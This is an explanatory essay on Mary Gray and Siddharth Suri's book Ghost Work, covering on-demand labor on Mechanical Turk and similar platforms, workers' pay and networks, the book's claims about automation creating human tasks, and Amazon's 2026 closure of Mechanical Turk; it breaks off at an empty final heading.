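# Ghost Work: Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's study of Mechanical Turk and on-demand labor

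## What is ghost work, and how did Gray and Suri study it?

*Ghost Work: How to Stop Silicon Valley from Building a New Global Underclass* is a 2019 book about people who do small paid tasks over the internet, usually unseen by whoever uses the results. For example, a woman in Houston checks photographs that dating-site users have flagged as obscene, and a father in another American town labels pictures of sofas so that a search engine can recognize them. Anthropologist Mary L. Gray and computer scientist Siddharth Suri, both of Microsoft Research, wrote the book after studying such workers in the United States and India for five years. They argue that much of what customers take for artificial intelligence (AI) depends on this labor, that automation keeps creating more of it, and that employment law has no proper category for the people who do it.

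Gray wanted to know who the workers were. Gray and Suri (2019) recount that when she asked people who were hiring them, the answers ranged from "I don't know" to "Why would I want to know that!?" Suri had himself hired workers on these platforms for years to take part in behavioral experiments, but he knew little about them because the software hid them from him. Gray and Suri write that when they began, in 2013, only economists, computer scientists and businesspeople were discussing this labor market, and only in terms of efficiency. That is slightly overstated, since in *Crowdwork*, an early set of slides, they credit Lilly Irani and Six Silberman with Turkopticon, a tool that let workers judge the reputation of those who hired them.

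### How a program hires a person

Programs talk to one another through an application programming interface, or API: a fixed list of instructions that one program will accept from another. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a public marketplace for small online tasks that ran from 2005 to September 2026, extended the idea to people. A programmer could write code that posted a task, collected the answer and paid for it, all without speaking to anyone. The exchange goes like this:

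1. The requester, meaning the person or company with work to be done, posts a task through the API with a price and some instructions, which may be no longer than two sentences.
2. A worker browsing the site claims the task, often within seconds, since somebody else will take it otherwise.
3. The worker does the task, sometimes against a timer, and submits an answer.
4. The requester, or the requester's software, accepts or rejects the answer.
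5. Acceptance releases the payment. Rejection means no pay, and it also lowers the share of approved tasks on the worker's record. On MTurk even a score in the low nineties put most tasks out of reach.

The requester sees the worker only as an ID, such as A16HE9ETNPNONN, and the worker sees little of the requester beyond the task description. Unlike a processor, people don't always give the same output for the same input, so requesters often put one question to several workers and take the majority answer. The *Crowdwork* slides describe the API as leaving "only work and pay", with no colleagues, benefits or prospect of promotion. They also raise the question of whether this is altogether bad. A requester who cannot see a worker's sex or religion cannot easily discriminate on either.

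The book illustrates the process with an Uber ride in Chicago. A driver, Sam, has shaved off his beard. Uber's Real-Time ID Check, introduced in 2016, compares the selfie he took that morning with the photograph on file, finds a mismatch and suspends his account. Uber's software then sends both pictures to CrowdFlower, a company that sells access to online workers, and they reach Ayesha at her kitchen table in Hyderabad. She compares the eyes and dimples while a timer runs down, and clicks "okay". Sam's account reopens as he pulls up to the curb. If Ayesha's answer had failed a preset check, she would have earned nothing and had no real way to complain. Gray and Suri estimate that such exchanges happen in one of every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or about 13,000 times a day.

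Gray and Suri say they imagined this exchange after spending time with Ayesha and workers like her, and that they never saw the work she could do for CrowdFlower. The passenger and the driver are invented. The scene explains the mechanism well, but it should not be treated as an observation of anyone's working day.

Ayesha steps in because a live system can't resolve a case on its own. In much content moderation, software also removes what it can and sends the doubtful cases to people. During the 2012 presidential campaign, Mitt Romney's phrase "binders full of women" shot up Twitter's list of trending topics, and the company needed workers to decide in real time whether the surge was a hack, a glitch or real interest.

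The other job is labeling examples, called training data, before a system can answer anything. Someone who searches for "camelback couch" gets pictures of couches with curved backs because the search engine's software has learned from at least a few hundred images that people had already labeled "camelback couch". Justin, the father with the sofas, did not know what a camelback couch was when he began, and he spent a long time looking up furniture terms, unpaid, before he could answer. The two jobs overlap, since an answer that a person supplies when a live system fails can later be used as training data. But their futures may differ, because a company might finish labeling couches, while new kinds of cases can always come up in a live service.

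### A condition or a kind of job?

On-demand work is paid work that an online platform hands out task by task, with no lasting employment. In their introduction, Gray and Suri call it "neither inherently good nor bad" but write that the jobs can "slip into ghost work" when nobody has defined them and the consumers who benefit cannot see them. Their *Ghost Work Reader's Guide*, a companion to the book, defines ghost work as "labor conditions that fail to see or intentionally devalue" what people contribute.

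The book does not keep to this definition, and in some passages "ghost work" just means the jobs. Its first page gives the name to an "opaque world of employment". It applies the term to all four platforms Gray and Suri studied, including a nonprofit that it holds up as a model of decent treatment. It also describes people who are content "doing ghost work" because it fits around their children.

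If ghost work means a condition of work, reformers could end it and keep every task, but if it means the job itself, only eliminating the job would end it. In that second sense, every platform worker also counts as a ghost worker. The first sense is stricter and more useful, and the book's proposals depend on it because they assume that people could do the same tasks on better terms. But it is imperfect, because the guide's "or" means that a well-paid worker whom nobody sees would still count.

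### Four platforms

Gray and Suri chose four platforms that ranged from hands-off to closely managed. MTurk was among the first to sell this kind of labor, and its rules became the pattern for others. The Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) is Microsoft's internal marketplace, similar in design to MTurk but staffed through outside suppliers. It represents the in-house platforms that, they say, every large technology company maintains. LeadGenius, a startup formerly named MobileWorks, finds sales contacts and company information for business clients. Amara is a nonprofit whose workers caption and translate video, most notably for TED talks. Gray and Suri included LeadGenius and Amara to show how complex on-demand work can be and how far a company can improve its conditions.

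Gray and Suri write that studying the four sites side by side showed that their conclusions hold broadly across the on-demand economy. That claim is somewhat too broad, because all four sites deal in information work done at a keyboard, and none dispatches drivers, couriers or cleaners.

### The fieldwork and the surveys

The book draws on more than 200 interviews, tens of thousands of survey responses, and dozens of behavioral experiments and analyses of workers' social networks. It also draws on studies of the people who built the platforms and those who hired through them. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, a 2016 conference paper by Gray, Ali and colleagues, covers the Indian half of the work and describes the method in detail.

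Between September 2013 and March 2015 the team interviewed 118 workers in India: 62 from MTurk, 33 from UHRS, 21 from LeadGenius and two from Amara. Interviews lasted one to three hours, usually in homes, cafés or parks, and the team paid each participant the equivalent of $15. Most participants showed the researchers how they did their tasks. Gray spent six months in the field, and two research assistants stayed for the full 18 months, chiefly in Hyderabad, Bangalore, Chennai, Kerala and Delhi. The team spent an average of 40 hours a week with a core group of 40 participants, joining them at cricket fields, bazaars, mosques and temples. This fieldwork is the study's main strength, because it turned up details that a questionnaire would not have, such as a worker's sons helping her decide whether a phrase is obscene.

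A researcher who posts a survey on MTurk will hear mostly from people who like taking surveys. The team therefore also hid the invitation inside ordinary work. For example, after sorting ten emails, a worker saw a link offering extra pay for answering questions. The supplier arrangement on UHRS ruled this out. On Amara and LeadGenius, the researchers depended on managers to circulate the link, and they promised workers that managers would not see their answers. The paper reports 1,364 completed surveys from the first year. Of the respondents, 684 used UHRS, 451 used MTurk, 188 used LeadGenius and 168 used Amara, with some working on more than one platform. The book's chapter on motives uses a larger set of 1,729.

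The interviews and the computational work informed each other. Workers in India told the team that they phoned friends when a good task appeared, and the researchers acknowledged in the slides that they "would have never thought to measure task sharing" otherwise. So in the spring of 2014 they posted their own task on MTurk. They paid workers 25 cents to double-click their location on a map, which took under a minute, and then asked how they had found the task. In five weeks, 4,856 workers responded. *Ghost Work* (2019) maps their locations with circles sized by the number of workers. Some of the locations are unexpected. There were 671 workers around New York and 158 around Atlanta, but 265 around Coimbatore, an industrial city in southern India, compared with 46 around Hyderabad and 17 around New Delhi.

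The way the team recruited workers limits how far the findings generalize. The team had no list of workers from which to draw a random sample, so everyone in the study chose to take part. People who tried a platform for a day and left were less likely to see an invitation than people who stayed for years. Interviewees came from the surveys, referrals by other workers and online forums. Referrals and forums tend to lead to workers who know other workers, which could bias the study's best-known finding, that workers help one another. The mapping task partly addresses this problem, since anyone on MTurk could do it.

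All the surveys and interviews behind the 2016 paper were in English. Many of the tasks also required English, which makes this less of a problem, but UHRS offered work in Hindi too, and the study was more likely to miss people who relied mainly on that work. At Amara and LeadGenius, management sent out the survey, so workers with grievances may well have hesitated to open it, whatever assurances came with it.

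Gray and Suri worked for Microsoft, which built UHRS, the source of their largest group of survey respondents. Their jobs gave them access to a platform closed to outsiders, but also an obvious reason to be tactful about the company. *Ghost Work* still recounts an unflattering episode in Microsoft's history, the lawsuit in which long-serving temps won a $97 million settlement. Other researchers could check the findings about MTurk on MTurk itself, but they had no such way to check the findings about UHRS.

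### Twenty million workers?

The number readers most often take from the book is 20 million. Citing a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, Gray and Suri say that roughly 20 million American adults had earned money from on-demand tasks in the previous year. Later in the introduction they call this Pew's "best estimate" of the number of people in ghost work, but the survey does not support that.

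Smith (2016), in *Gig Work, Online Selling and Home Sharing*, reported that 8 percent of American adults had earned money in the past year through a platform that matched them with paid tasks. That is about 20 million of the country's roughly 250 million adults. Only 5 percent, or some 12 to 13 million people, had done tasks online. The rest had only driven for ride-hailing services, delivered shopping, cleaned houses or done other jobs. Ride-hailing drivers are hard to describe as hidden, since their passengers can see them.

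Even the 5 percent figure is generous, because it includes freelance coding as well as paid questionnaires and counts anyone who earned anything during the year. Of all the platform workers in the survey, 42 percent said the money was nice to have but not essential, and those who depended on it were less likely to do online tasks. The survey is also not an independent check on what counts as gig work, because Pew adapted its definition from Gray and Suri's research.

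Other counts in the book are lower. The JPMorgan Chase Institute found that 10.7 million adults had worked through an online platform at least once between 2015 and 2016. The Economic Policy Institute put the on-demand workforce at 1.25 to 2.5 million, assuming that ride-hailing made up most of it. Gray and Suri rightly object that official statistics undercount these workers, since a survey that asks only about a person's main job misses everyone who does tasks on the side. These figures suggest that more than ten million Americans did some paid online task in a year, but that far fewer lived on the income. The reader's guide describes the 20 million more carefully than the book does, as people who did tasks "either offline or on". A Kirkus review on Gray and Suri's website for *Ghost Work* (2019) is less careful and gives the 20 million as a worldwide figure.

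### The term since 2019

The term "ghost work" has spread more widely than the study's numbers. Rahman and Sultana (2025) built on it in *Ghostcrafting AI*, after eight months of fieldwork among platform workers in Bangladesh. They coined "ghostcrafting" for the way such workers make AI possible while going unrecognized, and described people renting computers in cyber cafés and masking their identities to get work.

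The term has also entered documents written for governments. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), by an international panel of experts, warned of a "ghost work" industry that had grown as companies delegated lower-level AI tasks to workers in low-income countries. It listed content moderation, proofreading and data labeling, and linked the growth to demand for training data, including the human feedback that developers use to train general-purpose AI. By then the meaning had shifted somewhat. Gray and Suri covered American and Indian workers equally and wrote mostly about platforms, whereas the interim report focused on poorer countries and outsourcing firms. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), kept the term in its discussion of the global divide in AI research and development. Its glossary defines ghost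 work as hidden labor that supports AI models, which is close to the book's looser use of the term for a type of job, regardless of the working arrangement.

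## What did the study find about the workers?

Most people who sign up for one of these platforms do a few tasks and leave, while a small group does most of the work. Gray and Suri divide workers into three types. Experimentalists try a platform briefly, and some quit because they feel cheated. Regulars come back for a few hours at a time, around classes, children or another job. Always-on workers treat it as a full-time job. Justin, who labeled the sofas, was an experimentalist who lasted no more than a month on MTurk and described it as "exploitative".

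Gray and Suri describe how unevenly the work is divided with the 80/20 rule, a rule of thumb that about 20 percent of workers do 80 percent of the tasks, though the exact percentages vary by platform. They report that at Amara, 10 to 20 percent of the people do 80 to 90 percent of the work. Work on MTurk was similarly concentrated. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) logged the activity of 2,676 workers between 2014 and 2017. The average worker had taken on 1,302 tasks, but half had taken on fewer than 130, and one person had taken on 107,432. A description of the typical worker therefore depends on whether one counts people or tasks, because most account holders work only briefly, while people who spend much of their lives on the work do most of it.

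The workers were mostly young and well educated. In their reader's guide, Gray and Suri report that almost 70 percent of MTurk workers and more than 85 percent of UHRS workers had at least a bachelor's degree. On both platforms, more than three quarters were between 18 and 37. Men made up over 70 percent of the UHRS workforce but about half of LeadGenius's.

### Why people do it

In the 1,729 surveys, 46 to 71 percent of workers, depending on the platform, named money as their main reason for doing this work. The rest named self-improvement, such as learning a skill, or self-determination, such as being their own boss.

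Workers outside the United States were less likely to give money as their main reason for working. Gray and Suri suggest this is because someone in India needs a computer, an internet connection and good English before earning anything, so those who sign up tend to have some financial security already. Workers with more education or other sources of income were also less likely to give money as their main reason, and younger workers were more likely to say they wanted experience or skills. Men and women worked about the same number of hours, but women worked more during the day on weekdays, and men worked more at night and on weekends.

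The main reason a worker gives for doing this work can be misleading. Asra, an engineering graduate in Hyderabad who has a housekeeper, told the researchers that she worked on MTurk for "money". When pressed, she said she wanted to buy her family gifts and to be part of something, although her family expected her to stay at home. Workers who say they want to be their own boss may partly be avoiding bad bosses elsewhere. Gray and Suri cite Pew's finding that about half of gig workers called the income essential or important. Of those workers, nearly half said they needed to control their own schedule, and another quarter said there were few other jobs where they lived.

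Some workers were attracted to on-demand work because nobody could see them. Kumuda, a mother of two in Chennai, comes from a lower Hindu caste whose women often do domestic work for richer families. She teaches computing and spoken Hindi, but MTurk is her largest source of income. She makes nearly 25,000 rupees (about $350) a month, more than her husband earns as a repairman and more than anyone else in her town. Lakshya, a mechanical engineer in Delhi, lost the use of his legs in a road accident, then applied for jobs unsuccessfully for at least a year. On UHRS he averages more than 150 tasks an hour, and in the month before the researchers described his work he had worked almost 200 hours, or nearly 30,000 tasks. His family is comfortably off, and he says he works to keep his mind active.

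Anonymity protected these workers from requesters, but the platform could still reject or suspend them. Gray and colleagues describe Joseph, a student in Kerala whose application for an MTurk account failed because his identity papers listed an old address. He bought an account from an agency, but it was soon suspended. He then worked through a stranger's account and gave the owner 20 percent of his earnings.

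Evidence from Bangladesh suggests that being anonymous to requesters can still help workers. Most of the 34 people Rahman and Sultana interviewed used freelance sites such as Upwork and Fiverr, where clients choose workers by their profiles. Twelve of them described discrimination in pay or treatment. One said clients offered South Asians $10 for a job worth $50. Another worked under an American friend's identity and earned far more than he could have under his own.

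### Four dollars an hour

Joan, the woman in Houston who checks flagged photographs, lives with her 81-year-old mother and depends on MTurk to pay for bills and groceries. After years of practice, she can make about $40 in a ten-hour day. That is about $4 an hour, compared with the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

Joan earned more than most MTurk workers. Gray and Suri write that only 4 percent earn more than $7.25 an hour, a figure almost certainly taken from Hara and colleagues, who used a browser extension that workers had chosen to install. It recorded when workers accepted and submitted each task. Dividing the reward by the time in between gives an hourly rate, so a 5-cent task that takes two minutes pays $1.50 an hour. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. Only 111 workers, or 4.2 percent, averaged more than the federal minimum wage.

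Workers' hourly pay is low partly because they earn nothing for the time they spend looking for tasks, doing work that a requester rejects, or starting tasks they abandon. Someone who earns $3 from an hour of accepted work and loses another half hour in these ways really makes $2 an hour.

Workers lost the least time to rejected tasks. Requesters rejected only 0.6 percent of the tasks whose outcome Hara and colleagues knew. Workers abandoned 12.8 percent of tasks, and these took up almost a third of the logged time. The logs did not record why workers gave up, but confusing instructions and broken web pages are likely reasons. Some workers may also have abandoned tasks to protect their approval scores.

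The estimate for abandoned tasks is probably too high. Workers often accept several tasks at once so that nobody else can take them, and the same minutes are then counted for each task. When Hara and colleagues counted overlapping time only once, the total fell from about 144,000 hours to 98,000. But their estimate of the time between tasks, about 4,600 hours, is certainly too low because it includes only gaps of up to a minute, so a ten-minute search for work is not counted. The typical wage does not depend much on the method. Hara and colleagues calculated it in three ways, and the median stayed between $1.77 and $2.11.

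The 4 percent figure has other weaknesses. People who install a tool to track their hourly pay may not resemble other workers, and the American minimum wage is a poor measure of what $2 is worth in Chennai. The figure is also weak evidence of how many people could make a living at that rate. Half of the 111 high earners had done 12 tasks or fewer, so a few well-paid surveys could have qualified someone as a high earner.

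Joan had years of experience but earned little more than half the minimum wage. Her earnings make it hard to accept Gray and Suri's claim that experienced workers can earn hourly wages comparable to those in ordinary service jobs, although some surely did. Gray and Suri make a better case when they compare the whole job, since a shop job may also involve a long commute and a schedule that changes every week.

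### Algorithmic cruelty

Gray and Suri use "algorithmic cruelty" for the "thoughtless processing of human effort through APIs". The harm takes several forms:

- **Timers.** A worker who runs out of time gets no pay for the task, however difficult the case was.
- **Rejection.** As in the Uber example, workers usually cannot contest it. Fareed, who supported his family in Hyderabad through MTurk, had more work rejected when he was new and did not yet know the requesters or understand their instructions.
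- **Suspension.** Workers in both countries told the researchers that they had lost their accounts and their final payments without explanation or appeal.

Gray and colleagues acknowledge that platforms have a reason to keep their suspension rules secret, since publishing them would help cheats get around them. But honest workers have to guess what the rules are. Akbar, a 19-year-old in Hyderabad, lived close to several friends who also used MTurk. They worked from separate internet connections because they feared that sharing one would get them all banned.

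Nonpayment is common in freelance work generally, including work managed by software. In a 2016 national survey that Gray and Suri ran with Pew, 30 percent of gig workers said they had gone unpaid for work at least once. They also cite a 2015 finding by the Freelancers Union, an American membership organization, that 70 percent of freelancers had at least one client who did not pay. The 30 percent figure is consistent with MTurk's low rejection rate of 0.6 percent, because a worker who submits 1,000 tasks at that rate can expect six rejections. Gray and Suri argue that the real difference is that a freelancer can usually call or email somebody about an unpaid invoice, while a platform worker often cannot.

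Human contact does not always help, though. Rahman and Sultana interviewed 34 workers in Bangladesh who dealt directly with their clients. Some clients demanded extra work for free, and workers agreed because one bad review could lose them future jobs. Twelve workers also described penalties or bans from automated systems with too little explanation or human review. One was testing whether a chatbot could detect offensive language, and the platform flagged his account because his test file contained some.

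"Cruelty" is a slightly misleading word here because it blames software. People decide how long the timer runs, what counts as a failed check and whether anyone reads the appeals. A platform that wanted to reduce most of these harms could do so fairly cheaply, though it would have to pay staff to review disputes.

### Who sets the price?

Requesters set the prices on MTurk, and according to Gray and Suri, 10 percent of them posted about 98 to 99 percent of the tasks. This helps explain why Hara and colleagues found that the average requester paid $11.58 an hour, well above the minimum wage, even though the average worker earned $3.13. Many requesters who paid well posted only a handful of tasks, while others posted huge batches at very low rates, such as a median of $1.13 an hour for copying text from images.

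A large requester can pay little only if workers will put up with it. Economists call an employer's power to hold down wages monopsony, and they measure it by how many workers leave when pay falls. Suri and three economists estimated this for MTurk in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020), using a large set of tasks collected from the site and data from five experiments that had varied pay at random. Both methods gave a labor supply elasticity of around 0.1. The elasticity is the percentage change in the labor on offer divided by the percentage change in pay. If 1,000 people would do a task for 10 cents and the requester cuts the reward to 9 cents, only about 10 of them will leave. In a perfectly competitive market, almost everyone would leave.

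In *Examining the market power of on-demand labor platforms in the gig economy*, a summary for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Works (2018) explains that the researchers looked at whether a higher reward attracted workers to a task and whether a bonus persuaded people who had already accepted a job to do more.

In the textbook model, an employer who fully exploits an elasticity of *e* pays workers a share *e*/(1 + *e*) of the value they add. With *e* = 0.1, that is about 9 percent. This is what a requester could pay in theory, not a measurement of what workers received. Many requesters clearly paid more than they had to.

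The low elasticity is surprising because changing requesters on MTurk takes only a few clicks, and three quarters of MTurk workers also used other platforms. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, trace monopsony power to the difficulty of finding other work, differences in which jobs people prefer, and concentration among employers. The difficulty of finding other work and the concentration among employers were both substantial on MTurk. Workers could easily leave a bad requester, but they then had to find a better one among thousands of listings before someone else took the task.

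Workers do better on some other platforms. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, studied short-term remote work in a market with many more job seekers than jobs. They found that workers still kept a substantial share of the gains and charged well above their costs, partly because employers did not see them as interchangeable. MTurk showed requesters little more than an ID and an approval score, so a good worker had few ways to stand out and ask for higher pay. The anonymity that protected Kumuda and Lakshya from prejudice probably also weakened their bargaining position.

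### A crowd or a network?

Gray and colleagues found that some workers in India helped one another in three ways. They helped with administration, such as opening accounts, avoiding scams and cashing Amazon's paper checks in towns without a bank. They also told each other about good tasks and reliable requesters. Fareed's friends would ring his phone and hang up before he answered, a free way to tell him to get to his computer. Workers also helped each other with the work itself. Poonam and Sanjay, a married couple on UHRS, swapped tasks so that she handled language and he handled design.

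The surveys suggest that the first two kinds were far more common than the third. About a quarter of MTurk workers in both countries had heard of the site from a friend. When the team posted its 25-cent mapping task, 41 percent of workers found it through an online forum and 36 percent by searching MTurk. But only about 10 percent of survey respondents said they would ask a forum or a friend when they did not understand a task's instructions.

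To find out how far these ties extended, Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, asked MTurk workers to map their contacts. For $1, each worker chose a nickname, swapped nicknames with other workers they knew, and typed in the ones they received, each of which added a link to the map. The 10,354 people who took part probably included most of the active workforce, since an earlier estimate found that about 11,800 workers were available to seven research laboratories.

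Only 1,389 of the workers, or 13.4 percent, were connected to any other worker. Of these, 994 belonged to a single group, and the next largest group had 49 members. Americans made up most of the large group and met mainly on forums. Connected workers in other countries were mostly in small clusters and usually talked one to one, often about daily life, which fits what the researchers saw in India.

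The map probably misses many ties. Two people could appear as linked only if both did the task and one of them entered the other's nickname. Yin and colleagues deliberately paid nothing extra for links, because a bonus would have encouraged people to invent them, but this also gave busy workers a reason to skip the step. The map could also overcount ties somewhat, since the task itself may have prompted strangers to start talking.

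Even so, the missing links probably wouldn't turn most workers into a close community. More than half of the workers without a link said they used a forum, so many of them could get advice without knowing anyone. A stranger's tip about a good task is useful, but it is very different from having a friend who will call when one appears. The crowd contained a network, but a much larger number of people worked alone and sometimes read the forums, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that the crowd "is a network" is too broad.

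Connected workers were more successful by the available measures. Among them, 11.4 percent held Amazon's "Masters" qualification, a mark of quality that opened up more tasks, compared with 6.9 percent of the others. Their average approval rate was 98.6 percent, against 97.4 percent, and they tended to find the mapping task sooner. The reader's guide makes a stronger claim, that the most successful workers share an ability to lean on one another. But Yin and colleagues warn that these are only correlations. Having friends on the platform may help workers succeed, but successful workers may also stay long enough to make friends. Of the connected workers, 55 percent had been active on MTurk for more than a year, compared with 46 percent of the rest.

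Rahman and Sultana found similar habits in Bangladesh a decade later. Workers fixed each other's technical problems in WhatsApp groups, and one got his first foreign client after a more experienced friend rewrote his reply. The researchers recruited partly through training centers, where workers are especially likely to know one another, so their sample can't show how common such help is. Peers also gave some workers bad advice, telling them to bid at rates too low to live on. Habib, who learned the trade in cyber cafés and now runs a training center in Dhaka, thinks newcomers depend on their peers less than he did because they can use YouTube, Reddit or ChatGPT instead.

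## Does automation keep creating work for people?

Gray and Suri argue that automating one kind of work creates another. They call this the "paradox of automation's last mile", the last mile being whatever people can still do that software cannot. In their account it works as a cycle, and content moderation is a good example:

1. A company automates a task, such as removing obscene pictures from a social network.
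2. The software fails on some cases. It can't always tell a thumb from a penis.
3. The company pays people like Joan to decide those cases.
4. Engineers use the answers to train the software, which then handles more cases alone.
5. The company moves on to something harder, such as hate speech, and needs people again.

Amazon sold parts of this cycle as products through its cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* describes a service that let customers send their software's doubtful predictions to people for review. Customers of SageMaker Ground Truth, a service for labeling training data, could let software decide which items needed a person. AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* recommends this option for reducing manual effort. Under Amazon's *Participation Agreement* for MTurk, the company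 could also keep workers' answers and use them to improve its own machine learning products.

The cycle can go on indefinitely even as the amount of human work falls. The number of human tasks is the number of cases, times the share the software can't settle, times the number of people who answer each one. Gray and Suri estimate that Uber has 13,000 identity checks a day, one for every 100 pickups, which implies 1.3 million pickups. If better software needed help with only one pickup in 1,000, the number of checks would fall to 1,300 a day, and Uber would need ten times as many rides to create the same amount of work.

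### A strong claim and a weak one

Gray and Suri state the paradox in two ways on the same page. The weaker claim is that we can't be sure the last mile will ever be completed. Almost any evidence is compatible with this, so it is hard to dispute or test. The stronger claim is that "the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans". A single project that automated a job and created no new tasks would disprove it, but a project that eliminated 10,000 jobs and created one afternoon of labeling would be consistent with it.

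Neither claim implies anything about how many jobs there will be, what they will pay, or whether people who lose the old work will get the new work. Gray and Suri describe the new work as temporary. In their reader's guide, they make a much larger forecast, that platforms will probably turn 60 percent of today's global employment into some form of on-demand gig work by 2055. They get this number by assuming that platform work and temporary staffing will keep growing as they had been, so the forecast could be completely wrong even if the paradox is true.

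The strong claim also assumes that at the last step of the cycle, when a company takes on a harder task, people will do it better than the company's software, or at least well enough to correct the software. Otherwise the company won't hire them. That assumption was usually safe in 2019, but it is much less safe when a model that has just learned one task can already do the next.

### What the textile mills can show

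In the late 1800s, textile mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, paid farm families to make shirt decorations by hand because the work was too delicate for the factory machines. Gray and Suri compare these families with the workers who test search engines today. They also mention women and children who assembled matchstick boxes for pennies, and companies that sent medical transcription and call-center work to poorer countries in the late 1990s. They conclude that technological progress has always depended on "expendable, temporary labor pools".

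These cases show that mechanizing an industry can leave a lot of handwork, and that employers often give it to people with little bargaining power. They are poor evidence that mechanization always leaves such work, because Gray and Suri chose cases in which the human work survived. A fair test would also include work that mostly disappeared, such as connecting local telephone calls, which switchboard operators did until callers could dial for themselves.

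The comparison with Lowell also fails at the fourth step of the cycle. The mill's machines didn't get better at sewing as farm families sewed more decorations, but a worker who labels photographs helps build the software that will label the next ones, so people may be needed for this kind of last-mile work for much less time. Outsourcing is an even weaker precedent, because companies moved call centers abroad for cheaper labor once the internet made it practical, whether or not they had tried to automate them.

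### Do new tasks make up for the old ones?

Economists have tried to measure both the loss and the creation of work. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe production as a range of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. They use the term "reinstatement effect" for the shift of work back to people when new tasks arise in which people have an advantage.

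In the model, tasks run from *N* − 1 to *N*, with the ones that suit people best at the top, and machines do everything up to *I*. In its simplest version, workers receive a share *N* − *I* of total income. If *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.4, they get 60 percent. If automation raises *I* to 0.5 and new tasks raise *N* to 1.05, they get 55 percent. Workers may still be better off, because automation also makes the economy more productive, so their smaller share can come from a large enough total to be worth more.

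Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labor in the United States by 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35 percent. These figures are rough, because Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred them from changes in labor's share of income within industries. But they suggest that new tasks kept appearing, as Gray and Suri would expect, and that after 1987 there were too few to make up for the losses.

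Gray and Suri don't compare the number of jobs automation creates with the number it eliminates. They mention a report that robots had replaced 60,000 workers at Foxconn, which makes iPhones, and object that such numbers obscure the jobs automation creates. The objection is reasonable, but they don't say how many jobs that is.

### What the book thought AI could not do

The book's examples from 2019 are out of date. Current models can recognize a camelback couch in a photograph without anyone labeling couch pictures for them, because they learned from huge numbers of images and captions on the web. People wrote those captions, but nobody hired them task by task to do it.

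The book also listed hate speech and sarcasm among the things software could not reliably recognize. Current models can classify hate speech and explain why a post is sarcastic, in many languages. People still have to set a platform's rules, and they disagree about borderline posts, but this work takes far fewer people than reading posts one by one.

The argument fails most clearly on calendar assistants, because Gray and Suri made a prediction about them. They thought that as companies offered AI assistants to manage calendars and book flights, "we'll need more and more people" to step in. This was sensible at the time, since Facebook's assistant M, which closed in 2018, had relied on contractors to handle many requests. Today's AI agents can compare calendars, send invitations and book flights without a hidden worker behind each request. They can also draft an amended tax return or suggest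 wedding venues to suit a couple's tastes, which the book also gave as examples of tasks that required human discernment.

Gray and Suri warned readers not to be too impressed by AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the world's best player of the board game go in 2017. They pointed out that go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most of life. They also wrote, mistakenly, that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against AlphaGo. DeepMind's paper *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, without any human games.

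The mistake matters because AlphaGo Zero was an early example of a system that surpassed people without needing their labels, since a program can work out who has won a game of go. Gray and Suri were right that few everyday tasks are like this, but developers have since found that programs can check answers in mathematics and much of programming well enough to train models the same way.

### The end of MTurk

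Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the platform at the center of the book, closed in 2026. Classmethod (2026), in a summary of AWS changes dated June 30, listed MTurk's SageMaker version among the services that would close to new customers on July 30. Amazon added a banner to MTurk's terms saying that "existing users will not be impacted". On August 25, news broke that the whole marketplace would close on September 30.

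Most workers did not hear about the closure from Amazon. Krystal Kauffman, who had worked on MTurk full time and later helped run Turkopticon, wrote in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw a banner about it, and that the news spread mainly through workers' own forums. Amazon's email arrived 34 days before the shutdown, on August 27. As independent contractors, the workers had no right to anything more.

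Amazon gave almost no reason when it announced at the top of MTurk's home page, "Following an assessment, we've made the decision to close Amazon Mechanical Turk." Further down the page, it still advertised people as much more effective than computers at moderating content and doing research. AWS's *Amazon Mechanical Turk Getting Started Guide* still contained an equally dated claim, giving recognizing objects in photographs as its example of a job that people do better than computers.

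After the closure, requesters had until October 30 to approve or reject finished work, and Amazon said it would automatically approve any work they hadn't reviewed by then. According to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), workers originally had until the same date to check their payment settings, but the company later extended that deadline to November 30.

Part of the same notice, about Ground Truth and Augmented AI, is confusing. Amazon wrote that the closure "also applies" to both, but the only change it described was that their customers could no longer choose MTurk workers. Both services had stopped taking new customers on July 30, and AWS told existing customers that they could carry on as normal. They could still send work to their own staff or to an outside labeling company. The two services therefore stayed open to existing customers, but without MTurk's workforce.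 Those customers may not find this very reassuring, since AWS had made the same promise about MTurk in *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*.

Amazon was cutting back on much else at the time, so the closure does not prove that AI had replaced the workers. IT Brief New Zealand reported that MTurk's July change came with a large batch of others, including changes to software tools for debugging and monitoring models, which didn't involve hired labor. MTurk had also been in decline for years. Krista Pawloski, a Turkopticon organizer who started on the site in 2008, wrote in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that Amazon had been quietly divesting while competitors such as Appen, Prolific and Mercor took its business.

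Some customers still needed the workers. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* reported Pawloski as saying that insurance and travel companies were looking for replacements, and that some people still did the work full time. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* argued that the human data business had changed rather than disappeared, with AI doing more of the basic tasks and specialized companies selling the rest. This is probably right about the business, but it leaves open how much work remained.

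### When the workers used AI

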